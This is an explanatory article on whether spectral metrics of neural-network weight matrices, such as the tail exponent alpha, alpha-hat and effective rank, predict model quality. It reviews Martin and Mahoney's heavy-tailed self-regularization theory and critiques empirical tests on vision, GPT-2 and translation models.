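# Do the spectra of weight matrices predict model quality?

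## Weight spectra and measures of model quality

A trained neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that training adjusts. The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A spectral metric is any single number computed from the spectra of a model's weight matrices. Computing one requires only the weights, not data or a run of the model. Some researchers hold that certain spectral metrics show how good a model is. Others find that the metrics mostly reflect the model's size and training settings, and still others think spectra are useful only for detecting particular training faults.

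Predicting a model's quality from its weights appeals most to people who have the weights but did not build the model. Developers often release weights but not training data, so users cannot be sure that a test text is new to the model. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, made this case for industry, where one group gathers data, another trains the model and a third uses it. They added that for some models, such as chatbots, nobody has an ideal test. Good labelled data is also expensive, and a researcher who has trained twenty small variants of a new architecture would like a quick way to tell which ones are worth a larger training run.

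Weights carry information about accuracy, since together with the architecture they determine everything the network computes. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), predictors that used only simple statistics of the weights ranked image classifiers by accuracy with an R² (the share of variation a predictor accounts for) above 0.98. The paper also released 120,000 such classifiers. But its predictors were trained on networks whose accuracy was known. A spectral metric is more ambitious, because it is a fixed formula that is meant to work on a model whose accuracy nobody has measured.

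### Singular values and the spectrum of a random matrix

Multiplying an input vector by a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N ≥ M, rotates the vector, stretches it along M perpendicular axes, and rotates it again (either rotation may include a reflection). The singular values s₁, …, s_M are the stretch factors, in decreasing order. If they are 4, 2, 1 and 1, an input along the first axis comes out four times as long, and an input along either of the last two keeps its length. A matrix with a few large singular values and many small ones responds mostly to a few features of its input.

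The eigenvalues of the matrix X = WᵀW/N are λᵢ = sᵢ²/N, so they contain the same information as the singular values sᵢ. The histogram of these eigenvalues is the empirical spectral density. The division by N is a convention that papers apply inconsistently. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018), for example, defines X with the division but then writes its eigenvalues as plain squares of the singular values. The difference matters when comparing a spectrum with a theoretical curve.

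The usual curve is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967. Suppose the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². As N and M grow with their ratio fixed, the histogram of eigenvalues of X settles into a definite shape with two sharp edges:

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

Between the edges the density is

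ρ(λ) = (N/M) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

and outside them it is zero. Only the variance and the aspect ratio enter. For a matrix with N = 1024, M = 256 and variance 1, the ratio M/N is 1/4 and its square root is 1/2, so the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. In terms of W itself, every singular value lies between about 16 and 48. A reader who forgot to divide by N would find eigenvalues between 256 and 2304 and might wrongly conclude that the matrix was far from random.

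Developers normally start training from random weights, so the Marchenko-Pastur law describes the eigenvalues expected before training has any effect. An eigenvalue beyond the upper edge is evidence that training has changed the matrix, because along one direction the matrix stretches its input more than independent random entries would. In a finite matrix the edge is slightly blurred, by an amount that shrinks as M to the power −2/3. In the example the blur is about 0.02, so an eigenvalue of 2.26 is consistent with chance, but an eigenvalue of 5 is not. Martin and Mahoney observed such large eigenvalues in a small network that they trained to classify images. Before training, the eigenvalues of one 512 by 512 weight matrix ended at about 3.2. Afterwards most of them still filled roughly the same range, but several had moved well past it, the largest to about 7.2. They model such a matrix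 as random noise plus a signal added by training.

"Signal" here means only that the entries are no longer independent draws with mean zero, so it need not be useful. If every entry of the 1024 by 256 example had a mean of 0.2 instead of zero, one eigenvalue would jump above 10 without any learning. The edge also depends on the variance, which an analyst has to estimate from the trained matrix, and the estimate depends on whether the outlying eigenvalues are included.

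### Metrics of scale and of shape

A spectrum of several hundred numbers is awkward to compare across models, so researchers condense it into summary metrics. Scale metrics, such as the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm, measure how large the weights are. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared matrix entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value.

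Shape metrics measure how the stretching is spread over the directions, and multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change them. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals M when all M singular values are equal and falls towards 1 as one comes to dominate. In Martin and Mahoney's small network, training left the layer's Frobenius norm almost unchanged and roughly doubled its squared spectral norm, so the stable rank fell by about half.

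Effective rank measures how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, like probabilities. The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of these numbers, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k.

Some authors normalise the squares of the singular values instead, which can change the effective rank substantially. For example, if a matrix A has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, their sum is 8 and the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which give an effective rank of 3.36. The squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, their sum is 22, and their shares give an effective rank of 2.28. The stable rank is 22/16, or 1.375. The table compares A with a matrix B that has singular values 2, 2, 2 and 0.

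| Metric | A: 4, 2, 1, 1 | B: 2, 2, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 4.69 | 3.46 |
| Spectral norm | 4 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.375 | 3 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.36 | 3 |
| Effective rank, from their squares | 2.28 | 3 |

A uses more directions than B by the first version of effective rank, but fewer by the second. Two papers could therefore report "effective rank" for the same two models and disagree about which model has the higher value.

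Researchers use both versions. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses unsquared singular values and divides the result by the smaller dimension of the matrix, which turns 3.36 into 0.84. Martin and Mahoney use squared singular values and divide the entropy itself by the logarithm of the number of nonzero singular values, which gives matrix A a score of 0.59. None of these choices is wrong, but an effective rank is hard to interpret without its formula, and numbers from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

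The tail exponent, alpha, describes the largest eigenvalues. In some trained matrices, the eigenvalue histogram has no clear right edge and falls off gradually, roughly as a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α). Eigenvalues ten times larger are a hundred times rarer when alpha is 2 and ten thousand times rarer when alpha is 4, so a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. Analysts estimate alpha by fitting a power law to the eigenvalues above some cutoff. Like the ranks, alpha does not depend on the overall scale of the matrix.

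A model has many weight matrices, so a metric for the whole model also needs a rule for combining them. Martin, Peng and Mahoney average over layers. For the norms, they average the logarithms. For the tail exponent, they use either the plain average or a "weighted alpha", in which each layer's alpha is first multiplied by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. The weighted alpha mixes shape with scale, as does their alpha-norm, which raises every eigenvalue in a layer to the power alpha and adds up the results. When a mixed metric predicts quality well, further work is needed to tell whether the shape or the scale is responsible.

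### What "quality" can mean

There is also no settled measure of model quality. For a language model, the first candidate is held-out loss, which is measured on text the model did not train on. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A loss of 2.6088 is a perplexity of about 13.6, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13.6 equally likely tokens. These measures are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, so researchers convert the loss into bits per byte of text to compare such models.

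The generalization gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. It measures how much better a model does on its training text than on new text. A small gap is not evidence of a good model, because a network with random weights does equally badly on both kinds of text and has a gap of about zero.

Quality can also mean downstream performance, which is what most users want: accuracy on benchmark questions, or on a task the model has been trained further to do (fine-tuning). *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) shows that these measures of quality can favor different models. The paper compares models in sets. Within each set, the models differ only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every training step. In one set of billion-parameter models, held-out loss was best at a weight decay of 0.6. The generalization gap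 kept shrinking as weight decay rose past that point, and reasoning performance after fine-tuning was best at 1.0. Whether a spectral metric picked the best model in this set would therefore depend on which measure of quality was used.

Whichever quality a study chooses, it usually asks whether the metric puts models in the same order. Rank correlation measures this. Spearman's version, rho, replaces each value by its rank, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and for n models without ties computes

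rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a metric ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and held-out loss ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank sum to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A rho of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation. Because only ranks count, loss and perplexity always give the same rho, and a metric with a rho of 1 can still be useless for estimating how much better one model is than another. Martin, Peng and Mahoney report Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time. In the example, eight of the ten pairs agree in order and two disagree, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, compared with a rho of 0.8 for the same rankings.

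The sign of a correlation also needs care, because a good model has a low loss but a high accuracy. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) computes rho between pretraining loss and downstream performance across successive checkpoints of a model, after flipping the downstream scores so that lower is always better.

### How closely pretraining loss tracks downstream performance

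Held-out loss is the easiest measure of model quality to collect, so it is natural to test spectral metrics against it. If a metric predicts loss, how much that shows about model quality depends on how well loss predicts the performance people care about.

Loss can predict average benchmark scores very well. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text corpora. They found that the error rate averaged over 17 benchmark tasks follows the curve Err = ε − k·exp(−γL), where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. From mostly smaller models, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value for one corpus, 0.14% for another and 2.94% for the third.

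The same method did much worse on single tasks. Its predictions for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, were off by 26% to 82%. The accurate average also depends on the choice of tasks and models. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of their small models beat chance by ten points, and when they left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

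In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had run. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse. The result for averages can still hold, because irregularities in single tasks can cancel out, but a claim about "benchmark performance" depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes.

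Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of held-out text can change the result of a comparison. They compared models trained on two corpora by their scores on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. One corpus seemed to give better results when scores were measured against loss on general web text, but the other did when the loss was on computer code. Small differences in how two groups set up the same benchmark also mattered, and one common-sense test scaled erratically in one group's results but cleanly in another's.

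Much of this trouble goes away when the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 snapshots of models to plot loss on benchmark tasks against loss on general text. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, even when one was a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) and the other was Mamba, which works quite differently. Changing the training data moved the models to a different curve. This is encouraging for comparing architectures. However, the benchmark loss was the loss on the correct answer, not the share of questions answered correctly, and the two can disagree. On one set of science questions, their Mamba model followed the curve closely but never scored above chance.

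Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, did check accuracy. They trained models of up to 600 million parameters on samples from one corpus, sometimes repeating the text many times and sometimes adding paraphrases of it. Mean accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve against held-out loss, whichever training recipe they used. For harder tests in mathematics and programming, where models this small score close to zero, they too used a loss-type measure. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, have since named this pattern "perplexity-capability correspondence". They explicitly assume it holds when they draw conclusions about architecture from small models.

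Noise is another reason to prefer averages when models are small. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracies on single tasks varied a good deal between snapshots, while bits per byte gave smoother trends. A researcher who tests a spectral metric against one benchmark on a few small models could easily find or miss a correlation by chance.

The link looks weakest after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues compared one-billion-parameter models with long training runs. The model with the lowest held-out loss, 2.6088, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than two others with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. Lower loss still tended to go with better results, but each set had at most ten models, and Han and colleagues call the correlations only suggestive. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 much smaller language models and then fine-tuned them on Python code. Pretraining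 loss did not reliably predict loss after fine-tuning, although it did predict loss on unfamiliar text without further training.

For spectral metrics, loss is therefore a reasonable stand-in for capability only when the models learned from the same data, none has been fine-tuned, and the user cares about an average over many tasks. Even then, predicting accuracy through loss adds error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) found that loss and similar measures fit benchmark accuracy closely under a single training recipe, with R² above 0.95. But predicting loss from the amount of computing and then accuracy from the predicted loss gave an average error of more than 6%, compared with about 2% for predicting accuracy directly. Predicting capability from a spectrum by way of loss also takes two steps, and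 the first has been tested less. Showing that a spectral metric tracks held-out loss is therefore not enough to show that it tracks capability.

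## The view that heavy-tailed spectra mark good models

The most developed case for judging a model by its weights is a theory that Martin and Mahoney call heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is anything in training that discourages a network from memorizing its examples. It can be explicit, such as a penalty on large weights, or a by-product of the procedure, as when training stops early. Martin and Mahoney argue that large networks regularize themselves and that the effect is visible in their spectra. On their account, correlations from the data build up in the weights as a network learns. In a well-trained modern network, they are so extensive that the spectrum follows a power law, and a heavier tail should mean a better model.

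### From random weights to a power law

The theory models a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal, W ≈ W_rand + Δ. The shape of the spectrum depends on how large the signal Δ is and how many directions it affects.

A weak signal leaves no visible mark. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and Δ acts along a single direction with strength |Δ|. Random matrix theory predicts that an eigenvalue leaves the Marchenko-Pastur bulk only if |Δ| exceeds (NM)^(1/4), and that it then sits at

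λ_max = (M/N + |Δ|²/N)(1 + N/|Δ|²)

For a 1024 by 256 matrix, the threshold is about 22.6. A signal of strength 20 produces no eigenvalue above the bulk, which ends at 2.25, while a signal of strength 40 produces one at about 2.97. So a network can have learned something even if its spectrum fits the Marchenko-Pastur law. Martin and Mahoney also note that networks with random-looking spectra can be fairly accurate.

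They distinguish five phases that appear as the signal grows, plus a degenerate sixth. To produce these phases, they repeatedly trained a small image classifier, changing only the batch size (the number of examples that training averages over before each weight update).

| Phase | Spectrum | Where Martin and Mahoney observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits | Batches of 250 or more |
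| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just past the upper edge | Batches of 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | A random bulk, with several eigenvalues far outside it | Batches of 32; LeNet5, a digit recogniser from 1998 |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk loses its sharp edge | Smaller batches; one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge; roughly a power law | Batches of 2; most large pretrained models they examined |
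| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | Only under an extreme penalty on the weights |

LeNet5 shows that a network can perform very well without reaching the heavy-tailed phase. Martin and Mahoney retrained it and examined a layer with 500 eigenvalues. Most of them fitted a Marchenko-Pastur curve that ended near 3.5, and a few lay between 5 and 25. The network still classified 99.25% of its test images correctly. Martin and Mahoney conjecture only that large, well-optimised networks have heavy tails, so a small network on an easy task does not contradict their conjecture, but it does mean that the phase of a spectrum is not an absolute measure of a network's quality.

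The theory also presents the phases as stages that a matrix passes through during training, but the evidence for this is less direct. The illustration of the full sequence shows a hypothetical run. In the baseline run described in detail, with batches of 16, the matrices moved from random-like to bulk+spikes within a few passes over the data and then changed little. The full sequence appeared only across separate runs with different batch sizes, and only in one of the two layers studied. The other layer showed four of the five main phases.

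Test accuracy generally improved as the batches shrank, and Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches work better because they cause stronger self-regularization. The experiment shows that batch size, spectrum and accuracy move together, but not that the spectrum is the reason for the accuracy. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, and a network with batches of 2 made 250 times as many updates per pass over the data as one with batches of 500. Heavy tails might only reflect that the weights had more chances to move away from their random start. The experiment also does not test whether the spectrum can identify the better of two networks trained with the same batch size, which is closer to what a user of a spectral metric needs.

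### What the tail exponent is supposed to mean

The Marchenko-Pastur law is no longer a useful comparison in the heavy-tailed phase, so Martin and Mahoney use a random matrix whose entries are still independent but include many extreme values. The probability of an entry of size x falls off as 1/x^(1+μ), so a smaller μ means more extreme entries. When μ is below 4, a very large matrix of this kind has a power-law spectrum with tail exponent α = 1 + μ/2.

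The theory's proponents acknowledge that this is an analogy. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), a later extension of the theory, reports that the individual weights of trained networks almost always follow a Laplace distribution, which has far fewer extreme values than a heavy-tailed one. The tail in the spectrum comes from correlations between the weights. The theory also doesn't explain why training should produce power laws. Martin and colleagues mention several possible mechanisms, such as random noise in the training updates, but don't choose among them.

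Users of the theory often consider a layer well trained if its alpha is between roughly 2 and 4, undertrained if it is above 4, and overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to its training examples, if it is below 2. In 2021, Martin and colleagues also expected values from 2 to 4 in well-trained networks, but they warned only about values well above 6, which may also mean that the spectrum is not a power law. Martin and Hinrichs put the good range at 2 to 6. The published ranges differ partly because matrices of practical size distort the relation between μ and alpha. In an infinitely large matrix, values of μ from 2 to 4 would give alphas from 2 to 3, but in real ones the fitted alphas spread up to about 6.

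The original theory treated heavier tails (smaller alpha) as better and set no clear lower limit on alpha. When Martin and colleagues fitted nearly 10,000 matrices from pretrained models, 70 to 80% had an alpha between 2 and 4, and 10 to 20% had an alpha below 2. They presented this as a nearly universal pattern. Martin and Hinrichs now interpret an alpha below 2 as a sign of overfitting and say that it is rare in the best open models. Some theory supports the claim that smaller alphas are better down to about 2, but the exact cutoffs come mostly from experience with fitted models, and the fits themselves have problems.

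### Alpha-hat and the WeightWatcher tool

To score a whole model, Martin and colleagues use the weighted alpha, which they write as α̂ and also call alpha-hat. For a model with L weight matrices it is

α̂ = (1/L) Σ α_l · log λ_max,l

where α_l is the tail exponent of layer l, λ_max,l is its largest eigenvalue, and the logarithm is to base 10. Lower values are meant to be better.

The formula approximates the logarithm of the alpha-norm. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1 and alpha is 2, the alpha-norm is 100² + 10² + 1² = 10,101, and its base-10 logarithm is 4.004. The formula multiplies alpha by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. The approximation works when the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum. Martin and colleagues describe the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue as a weight that gives "bigger" layers more influence on the average.

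Weighting alpha by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue also makes alpha-hat depend on scale. Multiplying a matrix by a constant c leaves alpha unchanged but multiplies the largest eigenvalue by c², so the layer's score rises by 2α log c. A layer with an alpha of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 10 scores 3. If its weights become √10 times larger, it scores 6, the same as a layer with an alpha of 6 and a largest eigenvalue of 10. Under the theory, however, an alpha of 3 is healthy and an alpha of 6 is borderline. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a larger alpha, which means a lighter tail, gives a lower and supposedly better score.

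This matters because many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. In such a network, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant has almost no effect on the predictions but changes alpha-hat.

Martin distributes the software for these calculations as an open-source Python package called WeightWatcher. To fit alpha for a layer, it tries many starting points for the tail and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the actual eigenvalues. It cannot fit layers with fewer than 50 eigenvalues. The package returns a table of results by layer and averages for the whole model. For VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms lists an average alpha of 3.06, an alpha-hat of 2.78 and an average log spectral norm of 0.89.

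Convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, have four-dimensional weights, so the analyst must first turn them into matrices. Martin and colleagues list three ways to do this. They cut each layer into many separate matrices because that was the fastest way and they needed thousands of runs.

### The survey of pretrained vision models

Martin and colleagues tested the metrics on published models trained by others. They downloaded the weights, computed the averages, and compared them with the accuracies the publishers reported, which they did not check themselves. They compare this approach to a meta-analysis in medicine. They tested two scale metrics (the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm) and two mixed metrics (alpha-hat and the alpha-norm).

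They looked most closely at four families of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Within each family, lower values of all four metrics went with higher accuracy. In the largest family, 19 ResNet networks, alpha-hat predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the Frobenius norm and 0.74 for the spectral norm. In the VGG family, the spectral norm had a higher R² than alpha-hat, 0.98 compared with 0.92.

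The other two families, one of five ResNets and one of four DenseNets, give little evidence about which metric is best, because all four metrics ranked every model in them perfectly. A random ordering of four models would be perfect one time in 24. The models within a family also differ mainly in depth. In the examples that Martin and colleagues plot, the shallowest network is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate, so counting layers might have ranked the models just as well.

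The study's supplement is more informative, because it gives Kendall's tau for 27 series of models, each with one architecture and one dataset. Martin and colleagues point to cases in which the norms failed and alpha-hat did not. For twelve ShuffleNets, a compact type of classifier, tau was 0.85 for alpha-hat and 0.09 for the spectral norm. For six SqueezeNext models it was 0.73 and −0.33. But there are also failures in the other direction. On a dataset of bird photographs, the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm both ranked six ResNets perfectly, while alpha-hat had a tau of −0.33. Averaging the values in the supplement gives this comparison:

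| Series included | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Alpha-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 25, without the two bird series | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 13 ImageNet series | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Alpha-hat, the theory's favoured metric, clearly beats the spectral norm in all three rows. Its advantage over the Frobenius norm, one of the simplest measures of weight size, is large on ImageNet, but the two are level across all 27 series. It is unclear whether the bird series should count, because Martin and colleagues say they omit that dataset for having too few models but then list its results. Including or excluding those series determines whether alpha-hat beats the Frobenius norm overall.

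Their own summary of the survey does not settle the matter, because it gives a mean R² of about 3.9 and a mean tau of about 3.8 for every metric, and neither quantity can exceed 1. The version that *Nature Communications* published in 2021 has the same numbers. According to the caption, the summary covers 108 pretrained networks, but 108 is the number of regressions (27 series times four metrics), and the supplement lists 211 models.

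The selection of series also favoured positive results. According to the caption, the summary includes only series in which the metrics correlated positively with test error. Martin and colleagues removed two EfficientNet models as outliers after looking at the plots and dropped an entire series that showed no trend with the norms. Seven of the remaining 27 series have only four models, although the stated minimum was five. The average correlations are therefore probably higher than a user would find on a new family of models, though this doesn't make the ImageNet result wrong.

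Another problem with collecting models instead of training them is that published models differ in depth, width, training recipe and sometimes data, all at once. Their publishers also had good reason to release only versions that worked. The survey therefore cannot separate the effect of a spectral metric from the effects of whatever else the developers changed. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* had an advantage here because its researchers trained their 120,000 small classifiers themselves. Martin and colleagues replied, fairly, that the study covered a narrower range of smaller models, and that lessons from such models may not carry over to large ones.

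### Where norms mislead, and how far the claim reaches

Martin and colleagues think that norms are reliable only for well-trained models. Their first example is a small ResNet whose accuracy fell from 91.45% to 91.02% after automatic compression. Among other ResNets, they had found that better models had smaller spectral norms, but here the original had larger ones than the compressed version. The original's average alpha was lower, which correctly indicated that it was the better model. They call this problem "scale collapse", in which the scale of some layers changes drastically while the rest of the network stays much the same.

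The example is weaker than it looks. The test set for this task has 10,000 images, so the two networks differ by 43 correct classifications. The original network also had two layers with alphas far above 6. Martin and colleagues consider these layers undertrained and conclude that compression improved them, even though the network's accuracy fell. If a drop in alpha can count as an improvement even when the network gets worse, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

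Martin and colleagues also plotted alpha layer by layer, and the plots show why they limit the claim. In the VGG networks, alpha rose from about 2 in the early layers to about 5 in the later convolutional ones, then fell back to between 2 and 2.5. In the deepest ResNet it stayed near 2 until close to the end. In the DenseNets it varied erratically and reached about 8. They suggest that information passes more easily through a network whose alphas are small and stable, an idea they call correlation flow. They speculate that DenseNets have too many connections and that this leaves many layers poorly optimised.

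This could be right, but the typical level of alpha clearly depends on the architecture. They advise that the metrics "should be used with caution when comparing models with very different architectures". The study supports only a trend within a series, although its introduction lists comparisons between architectures among its goals. Alpha-hat might be used to rank five depths of one design, but the study doesn't support using it to choose between a ResNet and a DenseNet. Other researchers have since retested these metrics on newer vision models and on models that translate or generate text.

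### GPT and GPT-2

The survey's evidence on language models consists mainly of five models from OpenAI. Martin and colleagues regard the original GPT as poorly trained because OpenAI used a smaller and worse dataset for it. GPT2-small has the same number of layers as GPT but was trained on better data. The three larger GPT-2 models have more layers and larger matrices, but OpenAI trained all four sizes of GPT-2 on the same collection of web text. The table gives the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue and the average alpha-hat. Dividing the average alpha-hat by the average logarithm gives an average alpha weighted toward layers with large eigenvalues.

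| Model | Matrices | Log of largest eigenvalue | Alpha-hat | Alpha-hat divided by the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 49 | 1.72 | 7.01 | 4.08 |
| GPT2-small | 49 | 2.54 | 9.62 | 3.79 |
| GPT2-medium | 98 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 3.78 |
| GPT2-large | 146 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 3.85 |
| GPT2-xl | 194 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 3.73 |

In the main comparison, alpha-hat wrongly scores GPT much better than GPT2-small. It even scores GPT slightly better than GPT2-xl, the largest of the five models. The norms produce the same error. Martin and colleagues attribute it to scale collapse, because many of GPT's matrices have unusually small spectral norms. Alpha alone correctly ranks GPT2-small ahead of GPT. GPT2-small has the lower average alpha, and none of its layers goes above about 6, whereas some of GPT's layers reach 12.

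Among the GPT-2 models, alpha-hat falls from medium to large to xl, as the theory predicts, but the last column hardly changes. Nearly all of the fall comes from the largest eigenvalue. Martin and colleagues report plain average alphas of 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 and describe them as decreasing with size, though the large model has the highest value. The larger models also have more layers with unusually high alphas, which Martin and colleagues call unexpected and attribute to undertraining. Within this family, then, alpha-hat works mostly through scale, and the shape metric, alpha, adds little.

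Martin and colleagues recommend alpha-hat for ranking good models within a series and average alpha for telling good models from poor ones. A user who does not know which situation applies has to decide that before choosing a metric, because the two can disagree, as they do on whether GPT or GPT2-small is better. A large disagreement between the metrics may be a useful warning, but the survey does not test that.

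The test of average alpha also compares only one pair of models, GPT and GPT2-small, which chance alone would order correctly half the time. The judgement that GPT is worse comes from what is known about its training data, not from a loss or a benchmark score. The models are not perfectly matched either, since GPT has a vocabulary of 40,478 tokens and reads up to 512 at a time, compared with 50,257 and 1,024 for GPT2-small.

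### SETOL and the ideal value of 2

Martin and Hinrichs's SETOL ("semi-empirical theory of learning") is an attempt to derive alpha and alpha-hat from physics. They start from a classic model in which a "student" network is trained to imitate a "teacher", and the overlap between the two measures how well the student generalizes. In their version, the teacher T is a trained weight matrix, and the students S are all the matrices whose spectra have the same general form as the teacher's. The overlap is R = SᵀT/N, and the squared quality of the layer is the average of the trace of RᵀR over the students, weighted toward those that match the teacher better.

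For very wide layers, this average reduces to a sum over the eigenvalues in the tail, Σ G(λᵢ). The function G comes from random matrix theory, and its form depends on how the analyst models the tail. One set of choices and approximations yields alpha-hat. The derivation makes alpha-hat reasonable to compute, but it does not show that alpha-hat is the correct measure, because other choices yield other formulas. The derivation also treats each layer separately and assumes that the model's quality is the product of its layers' qualities.

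The theory's main new claim is about ideal learning, Martin and Hinrichs's term for a layer having captured as much as it can from the data without overfitting. They propose two conditions for it: alpha equals 2, and the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1, or equivalently their logarithms sum to zero. Tail eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 meet the second condition, for example. The product depends on the overall scale of the matrix, so the analyst has to fix a normalisation before testing the second condition.

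A power law has infinite variance for every alpha up to 3, and its mean is also infinite when alpha is 2 or less. Infinite variance therefore doesn't explain why 2 would be special, though Martin and Hinrichs cite it as the reason a layer with an alpha below 2 should be hard to train further. In the comparison matrix with heavy-tailed entries, 2 is also the alpha at which the entries themselves stop having a finite variance, so it is a real mathematical boundary for that matrix. Whether it is also the best value for a trained network is an empirical question.

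Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory on a three-layer network small enough to train many times under controlled conditions. They report that the directions in the tail are enough to reproduce the network's test error, and that the product condition holds best when alpha is near 2. When they overloaded individual layers to push alpha below 2, the network performed worse and the layers showed hysteresis, meaning that their behaviour depended on their earlier training. They also found that the two conditions roughly aligned in large pretrained models.

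The alignment is a real finding, because the second condition does not imply the first. In an ideal power law, the tail eigenvalues can multiply to 1 for any alpha, provided that the tail starts at e^(−1/(α−1)), which is 0.37 when alpha is 2 and 0.61 when alpha is 3. But both conditions describe the same eigenvalues, and their agreement is not evidence that either one predicts accuracy. Only the experiments that measured test error address that question, and they used one tiny network. Martin and colleagues' 2021 warning about generalizing from small models applies here too.

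Martin and Hinrichs describe an alpha of 2 as universal for the best-trained layers, whatever the data, architecture or training procedure. This claim is stronger than the one about trends within a series, and it creates a problem for the metrics. If 2 is ideal and anything lower is overfitted, a good score should get worse as alpha moves away from 2 in either direction, but lower values of average alpha and alpha-hat always count as better. Given equal and sufficiently large top eigenvalues, a network whose layers all had an alpha of 1.5 would score better than one whose layers were all ideal.

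## The heavy-tail view tested on translation and text models

Most of the early evidence for the heavy-tail view came from image classifiers. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, ran the first systematic test on language tasks. Martin and Mahoney, proponents of the theory, were on the team, so the test was not fully independent. The design was stronger than in the earlier survey of published models because the team trained most of the networks and could vary one setting at a time.

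### The 360 translation models

The team trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English. Each model trained on 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs with one of eight learning rates, which control how far each training update moves the weights. One set of 200 models also varied in width, from 256 to 1,024, and another set of 200 varied in depth, from four to eight layers. Forty models belong to both sets. The team measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

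The study compared 28 metrics. Twelve need data as well as weights. The other sixteen need only weights and include the norms, stable rank, alpha and alpha-hat. The study also introduced new metrics by fitting other curves to the largest eigenvalues. One curve is an exponential, exp(−bλ), whose decay rate b is larger when the tail is lighter. Another is a power law with an exponential cutoff. The fit distance, another metric, is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of a fitted curve and the eigenvalues. It measures how well the curve fits, not how heavy the tail is. On every metric, a lower value should mean a better model.

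The team first estimated the best learning rate and depth for each of the five amounts of data by fitting a curve to the results and taking its optimum. Among these five optima, higher BLEU went with lower values of all six shape metrics, as the theory predicts. But there were only five points, and they differed mainly in the amount of data. Every model made 20 passes over its data, so a model trained on 2.56 million sentence pairs also received roughly 16 times as many updates as one trained on 160,000. The earlier batch-size experiment had the same confound. Three further experiments, on Wikipedia text, Reddit posts and a sentence-comparison benchmark, showed the same trend for alpha, but these models also differed in how much data they were trained on.

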